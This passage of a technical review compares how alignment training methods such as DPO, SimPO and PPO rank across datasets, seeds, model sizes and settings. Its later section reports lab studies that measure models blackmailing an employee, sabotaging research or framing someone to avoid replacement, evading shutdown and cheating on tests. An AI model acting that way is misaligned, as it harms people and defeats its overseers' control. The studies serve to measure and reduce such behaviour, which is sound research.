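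### DPO and SimPO over a range of settings

Before training, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, the strength $\beta$ and, for SimPO, the margin $\gamma$. Ahrabian and colleagues asked which method is the least risky choice for someone who can't try many settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF records with one safe and one unsafe answer, and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored its answers.

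Besides DPO and SimPO, they tested a method of their own, LN-DPO (length-normalised DPO). DPO's implicit reward adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it varies more for long answers than for short ones. LN-DPO divides it by the length:

$$L_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

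This is SimPO's loss with a different margin for each pair. If the reference model already gives the better answer a much higher probability per token, the new model has to separate the two answers by a wider margin.

These are the results at each method's best settings, converted from percentage changes relative to DPO:

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
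| Win rate against the dataset's better answer | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Average length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

The differences in win rate are small. When the reward model compared answers from each method's best model, SimPO beat DPO by 51.1% to 47.5%, and LN-DPO and DPO were practically level. Ahrabian and colleagues then repeated the comparison using each method's 75th-percentile model instead of its best. SimPO beat DPO by 54.3% to 44.3%, and LN-DPO beat DPO by 51.8% to 45.7%. Many DPO runs scored below the SFT model they started from. Lowering DPO's $\beta$ raised its scores on average but made them more variable, and 0.05 was the best compromise.

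The paper's conclusion changed between versions. The 2024 version, titled *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, described DPO's answers as long and of inferior quality and recommended SimPO as the best starting point. The abstract of the April 2025 version says the methods perform similarly at their peak but differ in how their performance changes away from that peak. The direct comparisons fit the later wording better.

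The peak results also favour SimPO because Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for it, but only five values of $\beta$ for DPO and six for LN-DPO. If scores differed only by luck, the best of 24 would on average exceed the best of five by about 0.8 standard deviations. The 75th percentile doesn't rise this way with the number of settings, so DPO's weakness there is a more trustworthy finding than the peak results.

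The change of dataset may not explain DPO's sensitivity to its settings. DPO could be just as sensitive on held-out SafeRLHF prompts, but there are no scores for those.

### Which prompts chose the settings

Ahrabian and colleagues chose each method's best settings by the average score on HH-RLHF, the target. Their peak results therefore apply to a developer who has target prompts and a way to score the answers. A developer without these has to tune on the source and may choose different settings.

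The two kinds of tuning can produce different winners. In this invented example, each method has two possible settings:

| | Source score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak penalty | 74 | 50 |
| A, strong penalty | 68 | 60 |
| B, weak penalty | 70 | 56 |
| B, strong penalty | 66 | 57 |

Tuning on the source selects the weak penalty for both methods. Method A then leads by 4 points on the source but trails by 6 on the target. Tuning on the target selects the strong penalty for both, and Method A leads by 2 points on the source and 3 on the target. Both results are correct, but only the first describes performance on an unseen target.

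Researchers in image classification ran into this problem earlier. They had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, in which a classifier trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and must then recognise objects in a new kind, such as cartoons. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) pointed out that some researchers hadn't reported how they chose their settings, so they could have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented eight of the methods, along with ordinary training, which minimises the average error. They tried 20 random settings for each and chose among them in three ways.

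The choice mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading cue. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is a method meant to ignore cues that don't hold across all the training data. The accuracies were:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images of the training kinds | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training kind held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
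| Images of the test kind | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has no advantage with the first rule but leads by 11.7 points with the last. Some of its settings evidently worked well on the new images but didn't score especially well on the training kinds, where relying on colour probably gave better scores. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM rises from eighth of nine methods to second when settings are chosen by scores on the test kind. The rise comes entirely from Colored MNIST, since IRM trails ordinary training by 1.8 points on the other six.

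Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any one selection rule. Their version of ordinary training also did better than every published result they compared it with. They suspected this was because of its larger network, altered training images and careful tuning. They concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

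In Karouzos and colleagues' source-only runs, PPO moved from last place on Reddit posts to first on news. That PPO model did worse on Reddit posts than the SFT model, so anyone tuning on Reddit posts would have rejected the run and tried other settings, while anyone tuning on news would have kept it. The reversal comes from using one fixed group of settings and could well disappear if the settings were tuned on either domain.

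### Larger searches

Some researchers have given every method the same tuning budget. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen algorithms in over 3,500 training runs. For each one they varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one setting particular to the algorithm, with three values of each, which makes 27 combinations. The starting models were versions of Gemma with 2 billion parameters. They trained and tested on Reddit summaries, then separately on HH-RLHF conversations. These are some of the win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge:

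| | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online version) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement-learning method than PPO and doesn't use clipping. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin. IPO's fall of 18 points is nearly four standard errors. A separate model was trained for each task, so the fall isn't a failure to transfer. A method can therefore change rank between two kinds of prompt even when it is trained on the same kind it is tested on. Someone who ran an OOD test in only one direction would probably attribute that change to the distribution shift.

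Most of the smaller differences are uncertain. Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts, which is enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, but GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries is only 1.3 standard errors. They estimate that the judge is right about 70% of the time. If that held equally for wins and losses, a model whose answers were always better would score 70% on average, so GRPO's 75% suggests that the judge's accuracy varies between models.

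The best settings also depended on the task. PPO's best learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for summaries and $10^{-7}$ for conversations, and IPO's was the reverse. Using PPO settings tuned on summaries to train for conversations would therefore have made the learning rate ten times too high. Many of the best runs used $10^{-7}$, the lowest learning rate in the search, so an even lower one might have worked better.

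A high reward does not reliably identify the best run if the model has learned to exploit the reward model. Spangher and colleagues found that some models collapsed into repeating the same output despite high rewards. One "summary" in their paper repeats the fragment "increa" over and over. They narrowed down the runs using both reward and ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary, before comparing win rates.

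*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of several offline methods. After this tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The original ORPO has no $\beta$ like DPO's. Adding one improved it, as did moving its imitation term into a separate SFT stage. ORPO's weak results on news and on new safety requests may therefore be partly due to its lack of a $\beta$ to tune.

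Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that differences between methods appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Every method does well on tasks that are very easy for the model, and none can help much on tasks that are far too hard. New prompts often change the difficulty as well as the topic, so one method's lead can vanish on the new prompts just because they are too hard. Using a larger model makes the same task easier, which can also make a lead appear or disappear.

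### SimPO from last place to first

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) examines the effect of model size, with about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. Li trained the models on 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested them on another 1,319. SFT used the dataset's solutions, while the preference optimisers used pairs of the model's own answers. The strict score counts a correct answer only if it has the required format, and the flexible score also accepts a correct number in other formats.

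| | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

By strict score, nine of the ten pairs change order between the two sizes, so $\tau = -0.8$. SimPO goes from last to first and SFT from first to last. (A version of GRPO scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, the best result at that size, but Li didn't run it on the larger models.)

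By flexible scoring, SimPO comes fourth of five at 7 billion parameters and DPO comes first. Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to exceptionally good formatting. But flexible scoring usually takes the last number in the reply, so SimPO's lower flexible score may mean that the model often keeps writing after a correct answer. In either case, SimPO's first place depends on using the strict score. DPO's rise from fourth place and SFT's last place at this size hold under both scoring rules.

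Formatting dominates the results even more at 3 billion parameters. Before training, the model scored 10.7% by the strict rule and 62.9% by the flexible one. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further. By the flexible score, all three methods made the model worse at mathematics, so ranking them by strict score mostly measures how well they taught an answer format.

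SimPO's settings are another reason for doubt. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for every preference optimiser, with $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. That $\beta$ is common for DPO, but SimPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens, so its values are much smaller in magnitude. Ahrabian and colleagues tried $\beta$ from 1.0 to 2.5 and recommend 1.0 or 1.5, with $\gamma$ at about 1.2. Lower values of $\beta$ did better within their range, but the lowest they tried was ten times Li's.

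To see what the difference does, let $\Delta$ be the average log-probability per token of the better answer minus that of the worse one. SimPO's loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\gamma)$, and its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta).$$

The second factor is the weight that a pair receives in training. It should fall once the model clearly prefers the better answer.

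| | $\beta=0.1,\ \gamma=0.5$ | $\beta=1.5,\ \gamma=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$ at which the margin is reached | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Ratio of average token probabilities at that point | 148 | 2.2 |
| Weight at $\Delta=0$ | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Weight at $\Delta=1$ | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight at $\Delta=2$ | 0.57 | 0.14 |

With Li's settings, a pair reaches the margin only if the tokens of the better answer are on average 148 times as likely as those of the worse one, and no ordinary pair comes close. Training therefore keeps pushing every pair apart with nearly the same weight, including pairs the model already ranks correctly. The small factor $\beta$ in front doesn't slow this down much, because AdamW, Li's optimiser, rescales the updates.

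This could explain why SimPO did so badly on the small models, but not why it did well on the large one with the same settings. Li also trained the large model with LoRA, but updated all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. Li tried both methods at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference, which makes LoRA an unlikely cause but doesn't rule it out at 7 billion. A search over $\beta$ at both sizes would show whether the reversal comes from SimPO itself or from one unusual setting. Until then, the safer conclusion is that results on a small model can be a poor guide to results on a larger one, even on the same prompts.

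### Random seeds

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models, because the seed determines such things as the order of the training examples. Li discovered that the original runs did not vary in this way. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which orders the examples when training can use several processors, has its own seed that defaults to 0, and Li's program never passed the run's seed to it. As a result, three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters with supposedly different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%.

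Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at that size with three seeds each. DPO now averaged 49.1% and none of its runs reached the old score. SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The ranking of the averages stayed the same, but individual runs would have given different rankings:

| Seed | IPO | KTO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 52.5% | 51.3% | 49.6% | 36.9% |
| 123 | 52.2% | 53.2% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
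| 456 | 52.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% | 41.1% |

KTO beats IPO by one point with one seed and loses by three with another. If a researcher trained each method once for a source test and again for a target test, the change of seed alone could reverse their ranking. Using the same trained models in both tests avoids this error, but the result applies only to those models.

The repeat runs don't cover the 7-billion-parameter models, for which Li reports several standard deviations as exactly zero. At that size, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points under strict scoring. That is about 1.4 standard errors, counting only uncertainty from the choice of test problems, and the random seed adds an unknown amount more. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT under strict scoring is much harder to attribute to chance.

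Li's standard deviations are also somewhat too small, because they divide by the number of runs instead of that number minus one. The usual formula gives 0.75 points for DPO instead of 0.61, and 2.2 for SimPO instead of 1.8. With few runs, the confidence interval is wide. For $k$ runs with standard deviation $s$, it extends

$$t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

to either side of the average, where $t_{k-1}$ is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. The interval for SimPO's three runs is therefore about plus or minus 5.4 points. With five runs and the same spread it would be 2.7. Three runs at the best setting is a common choice, for example in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which reports 95% confidence intervals on that basis for its 8-billion-parameter model.

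Too few seeds can also hide real differences. In another experiment, Li compared DPO with 19 other preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons, and Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO. But ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and even this difference was not significant. Given the spread Li reports, the experiment could reliably detect only true improvements of at least five points, so it can't rule out smaller ones that would still be useful. Li also used each loss's published default settings without tuning them. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies that vary by several points.

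### From school mathematics to other tasks

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on tasks that were not in their training. These were MATH, which contains 5,000 competition problems, and three general benchmarks of science knowledge and common sense (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The best and worst methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the average of the general benchmarks.

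Li describes the MATH ranking as another inversion, because SimPO rises from fifth to second and the GRPO variant drops from first to fourth. The scores don't support that:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36% | 27.04% |
| SimPO | 38.67% | 26.72% |
| KTO | 51.15% | 26.64% |
| GRPO variant | 58.00% | 26.58% |
| DPO | 49.08% | 26.50% |

A score of 27% on the 5,000 MATH problems has a standard error of about 0.63 points, so all five methods lie within one standard error of one another. Comparing the methods problem by problem would reduce the noise, but the gap between second and fourth place is only 0.14 points, or seven problems. The clear ranking on GSM8K therefore disappears on MATH.

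Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly within the training distribution. This holds in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the methods transfer equally well. A shift test can compare how methods transfer only if at least one of them clearly changes the target score, and on the general benchmarks every method stayed within 0.3 points of the model's score before training. Much of what the models learned from GSM8K may have been the answer format, which doesn't help on a multiple-choice test. In the source-only news experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, three of the five methods gained over 20 points on the target.

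### A minimum protocol

A study that claims a rank reversal between methods, and not just between two trained models, needs at least the following:

- The same number of settings for every method, perhaps four strengths and three learning rates, in a range that suits its loss. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, the search should continue beyond it.
- Two selections, one using validation prompts from the source and one using validation prompts from the target, with the final test prompts kept out of both. The source selection gives the main result for developers who have no target data.
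- The median and 75th-percentile results as well as the best, since many developers will try only a few settings.
- Five new training runs at each selected setting, leaving out the run that won the search, because it may have won by luck. Two runs with different seeds should be checked to make sure that they produce different models.
- Confidence intervals that resample the training runs as well as the prompts.
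- Two model sizes, one of them close to the size that developers will use.
- A check that each method beats the SFT model on the source. If one doesn't, its search has failed, and its rank on the target says little about the method.

For five offline methods at one model size, the search takes 60 runs and the repeats take up to 50. Li's runs at 7 billion parameters took about six GPU-hours each, at roughly $3 per GPU-hour, so the whole comparison would take 660 GPU-hours and cost about $2,000. Larger datasets or online methods would cost more. Li's GRPO variant, for example, used about twelve times as many GPU-hours as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters. A researcher who can't afford the full comparison would do better to compare fewer methods than to train every method only once.

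## Alignment training tested on unfamiliar situations at AI laboratories

The comparisons on summaries, harmful requests and mathematics changed the preference optimiser and kept the training prompts the same. When AI laboratories test alignment training on unfamiliar situations, they usually keep the training method and change the data or add an earlier training stage, so their results don't rank DPO against PPO. However, their models are often larger and closer to the ones people use. As in the earlier comparisons, two versions of a model can tie on one test and differ widely on another.

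Several of these studies use a test called agentic misalignment. The model works as a company's email agent and reads in the messages that the company plans to replace it. It also finds a way it could prevent this, such as blackmailing an employee whose affair the emails reveal. The score is the share of runs in which the model does something unethical, so lower is better.

### Training on scenes like the test

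*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to a gap in preference training. Most of the alignment data at that time was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but the good behaviour didn't carry over to an agent with an email account.

The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenes. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept the transcripts in which it didn't. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In a second version, a temporary instruction made the assistant reason about its values while it wrote the answers, and the researchers removed the instruction before training. A third dataset contained no such scenes. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice,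 and the assistant answers in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The rates below are averages over three kinds of scenario (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime):

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenes like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenes like the test, better-reasoned answers | 30 million | about 3% |
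| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |

The first result is surprisingly weak, given that every transcript showed the right action in a scene much like the test. Choosing transcripts by their score from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its RLHF training, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such scenes. If so, PPO with that reward would probably not have fixed the problem either.

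The last two rows are a tie, but the tie doesn't hold elsewhere. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, ahead of the models trained on either size of scene data. To see how this can happen, suppose that a share $w_k$ of a model's work consists of situations of kind $k$, and that it misbehaves in a share $m_k$ of them. Its overall rate is

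$$\sum_k w_k m_k,$$

but a test built from one kind of scene measures only $m_1$. Two models can both have $m_1 = 1\%$ and yet misbehave in 2% and 20% of situations of another kind. If each kind makes up half of the work, their overall rates are 1.5% and 10.5%. A model can reach 1% on the test by learning to decline whenever the emails contain a secret and a threat of replacement, or by learning why blackmail is wrong. Near zero there is also no room left for the better model to show its advantage.

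Anthropic's released models offer some support for this. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on scenarios like the test. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

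The experiment doesn't establish that training data unlike the test works better than data like it, because the advice answers were also better written. Claude reviewed each advice answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misalignment rate rose to 19%. The scene answers were never rewritten this way. Data like the test therefore did better when the answers were produced with only a temporary instruction, with a misalignment rate of about 3% for scenes and 19% for advice. The experiment lacks a run with rewritten answers to the test-like scenes, which would settle the question.

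The difference between 3% and 19% may also be partly due to dataset size, since the smaller set of scenes had ten times as many tokens as the advice. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, but they didn't control for the length of the transcripts.

These experiments mostly used SFT because it is quicker. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning, but give no figures. They did measure the effect of adding chat prompts to the reinforcement-learning data that combined harmful requests with varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model had no reason to use. This produced a small but significant improvement on the agentic scenarios. An academic comparison that trains every optimiser on plain chat may therefore understate how well they would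 all do on tool use.

### A small change to the data and 53 other evaluations

OpenAI tested transfer much more widely in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with invented conversations from twelve domains, such as law, education and engineering. In these conversations, they rewarded the model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the usual data.

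On new conversations of the same kind as those used in training, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The researchers then ran 53 public and internal evaluations, built independently of the trait conversations, on topics including deception, cheating on programming tasks and medical advice. The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of them, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. Those three are rank reversals, because the trait-trained model beat the baseline on the new conversations.

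Three further runs narrow down the cause:

- One model received only health conversations as its 5%. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. On programming tasks that can be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
- Another received every domain except health and science, and still improved on health evaluations.
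- A third received the full set of conversations, but with a reward for ordinary helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward had improved seven.

The third run kept the same prompts and changed only the reward, which makes it the most useful for comparing preference optimisers. Prompts alone therefore don't explain the transfer, and two studies with identical prompts may still get different out-of-distribution results because their raters valued different things.

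Some of the gain comes from extra refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the models on prompts that neither had refused. They report that the trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average, but seven of the 20 test the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average lead is about 6 points, with almost no lead on the tests of scheming and deceptive reasoning. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real users, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average.

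The trait-trained model also gained 7.1 points on a software-engineering benchmark, more than one would expect from training on conversations about honesty and fairness. This may be ordinary variation between training runs, which the published error bars don't include. A baseline that scored low by chance probably doesn't explain all the gains, because the run with the helpfulness reward scored about the same as the baseline on the alignment tests, while the health-only run clearly beat it.

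These results are evidence that the trait data transfers, but they don't show which alignment method transfers best, because the main comparison is with a model trained without that data. Training on Anthropic's advice conversations, or DPO on preference pairs drawn from the same scenarios, might have done as well or better.

### How differently alignment evaluations rank models

Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether alignment evaluations agree with one another. They scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations, ranked the models on each, and computed Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of evaluations. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

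$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places by which model $i$ moves between the two rankings. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average was 0.107. For 13 models this corresponds to a typical move of 5.0 places (the root mean square), against 5.3 for rankings that have nothing to do with each other. Knowing which model did best on one evaluation is thus little help in guessing which will do best on another.

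Jagadeesh and colleagues emphasise that the average correlation is above zero. Shuffling the scores at random gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials, so the evaluations have something in common. Part of what they share is general ability, and removing its effect lowers the average to 0.063. A single underlying factor accounts for 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with at most about 21% in shuffled data. When they used this factor, estimated from all the other evaluations, to predict the one left out, the average correlation was 0.288. A combination of tests therefore predicts the result of another test better than any single test does, but still only weakly.

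When several models score nearly the same on an evaluation, chance decides their order, which lowers the correlation between evaluations even if they measure the same thing. The 13 models also differ in size, generation and purpose, so the correlation might be higher or lower for six optimisers applied to one starting model. The low correlation is consistent with the improvement on 44 evaluations, because one change to the training can raise many scores together even if existing models differ on each of them for separate reasons.

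Evaluations of the same behaviour do not always agree. EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks both test whether a model cheats to earn a reward, but their rankings of the 13 models are not strongly correlated. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found something similar for training in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026). They used DPO and SFT to train four base models on one value at a time, for 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each run changed the model's adherence to 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one changed adherence to the other. The correlation was 0.45 for a measure based on the model's internal activations as it applied the values to concrete cases. The description of an OOD test therefore gives little indication of how far the test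 is from the training data.

### The same fine-tuning after different earlier training

In the academic tests on news summaries, changing the SFT data could change how the optimisers ranked. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolate the effect of an even earlier stage, which they call midtraining. After pretraining and before fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents, such as articles and reports, that discuss how it should behave and why.

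In the first demonstration, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B train on different documents. One set explains a preference for certain cheeses by the value of affordability, and the other explains it by a fondness for American culture. Both copies then train on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tends to prefer affordable items when asked about art, transport or fashion, while the second tends to take pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations are compatible with both values, so the fine-tuning loss favours neither. Similarly, two models can fit every preference pair equally well and still generalise differently because of what they learned earlier.

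The second demonstration uses agentic misalignment. The fine-tuning data is again simple chat, here with the assistant's reasoning included:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

These results are averages over four training seeds, which makes them more reliable than most results of this kind. With Qwen3, however, the advantage of midtraining shrinks as fine-tuning data increases, and with the most data both versions score close to zero. Li and colleagues point out that the test is then too easy to show a difference between them.

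Two months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a less encouraging result with different documents, whose effect faded as the tests moved away from the training data. The study used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's small reasoning models. One copy was trained on stories about AIs that behave well, another on stories about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics and programming. On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copy trained on stories about good AIs did best and the one trained on stories about bad AIs did worst. On chat evaluations the difference between these two mostly vanished, and on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on stories about bad AIs did better. On agentic tests the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly.

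In the most thorough independent check, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. A chat evaluation would not have revealed the difference, because both models knew the charter and endorsed it about equally.

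Baines and colleagues also repeated both of Li and colleagues' demonstrations. To see whether documents and cheese conversations together do more than the two separately, they computed

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{cheese}} + T_{\text{neither}},$$

where $T$ is how strongly the model shows the intended value. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six cases of twelve, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. With Llama, the model in the original demonstration, the effect appeared for American culture but not for affordability. They used one seed per case and had to reconstruct some of the data, so this casts doubt on the size of the effect without refuting it.

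The result on agentic misalignment held up better. Li and colleagues' released Qwen2.5 model scored 3.3% when Baines and colleagues tested it, even lower than the published 5%. They then trained their own versions and replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that contradict the intended behaviour:

| Qwen2.5-32B | No contradicting answers | 2% contradicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 44% | 65% |
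| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 6% | 31% |
| Lead of midtraining | 38 points | 34 points |

Baines and colleagues stress that midtraining is fragile, and a rise from 6% to 31% is a problem for a developer whose data contains a few errors. But fine-tuning alone deteriorated by almost as much, so the result doesn't change which of the two recipes is the better choice.

### Results that involve the training method

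A few of these studies vary the training method. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reported training Gemini 3 Flash on advice conversations much like Anthropic's, then testing it on four evaluations that differed from the training conversations in length, tool use or pressure from the user. SFT improved the model on all four. The team also tried DPO, using answers that lacked the desired trait as the worse ones. Plain DPO mainly made the worse answers extremely unlikely instead of making the better ones more likely, the same problem that makes ranking accuracy a poor guide to win rates. A bounded version of DPO was sometimes marginally better than SFT but harder to tune, and the team decided it wasn't worth the extra effort. They give no figures for the difference, so this is best read as practical experience.

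An October study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University has figures, though for SFT and GRPO. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, had Qwen3.6-27B write its own ethical dilemmas and grade its own answers, then trained one copy with each method on single-turn chat. AgentHarm measures whether a model refuses harmful tasks that involve tools while completing harmless ones, and InstrumentalEval measures tendencies such as evading shutdown:

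| | Before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, combined score (higher is better) | 77.0 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| Agentic misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |

The methods look equal on AgentHarm, but SFT does better on the other two tests. SFT also had a lower agentic misalignment rate when Zhang and colleagues used a simpler set of prompts (11.6%, compared with 25.1% for GRPO). However, the two methods used different training material. The SFT model learned to imitate selected answers, and the reasoning behind them, that the original model had written when given a description of good behaviour. GRPO rewarded only the final answers. SFT's advantage may therefore come from the reasoning in its training data rather than from the method itself.

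Baines and colleagues found that the choice of fine-tuning method can also affect how much of the earlier training survives. With a version of Gemma 4, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when followed by a variant of GRPO on the same examples, with the model answering without reasoning first. A policy that follows the charter and one that doesn't both earn full reward on those examples, so reinforcement learning does not push the model towards the charter.

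In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case. They deliberately used SFT to train two behaviours into a model, each of which answered questions under one label and refused them under the other. Reinforcement learning on questions with one label then favoured the behaviour that answered the training questions, which raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered it to zero on identical questions with the other label.

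## Choosing a method for a deployment

Published rankings change with the base model, the SFT data and the judge. A developer can use them to shortlist methods, but has to choose between them by testing on prompts like those users will send. Janiak and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from their results, in which no method was best on every quality they measured.

### A procedure

1. Collect several hundred prompts that resemble future traffic, for example from a pilot, old support emails or search logs. Sort them into kinds by task, topic, language and risk, and estimate the share of each kind. In a sample of 400, a kind that makes up 10% of traffic will usually show up as 7–13%.
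2. Decide what each error costs before looking at any scores. A harmful answer, a needless refusal, a wrong fact and an overlong answer all need a weight. Once the scores are in, it is tempting to pick weights that favour the method one already likes.
3. Shortlist two or three methods that the data and budget allow. A product that records only thumbs up and thumbs down has labels for KTO but no pairs for DPO, ORPO or SimPO. Keep the SFT model on the list too, since it sometimes beats everything trained on top of it.
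4. Give every method the same tuning budget and several training seeds, then score all of them on target prompts that nobody used for training or tuning.
5. Try changing the data as well as the method, starting with SFT on a mixture of source and target examples.
6. Combine the scores with the shares and costs, and choose the method with the lowest expected cost. If two methods are too close to separate, take the cheaper one.
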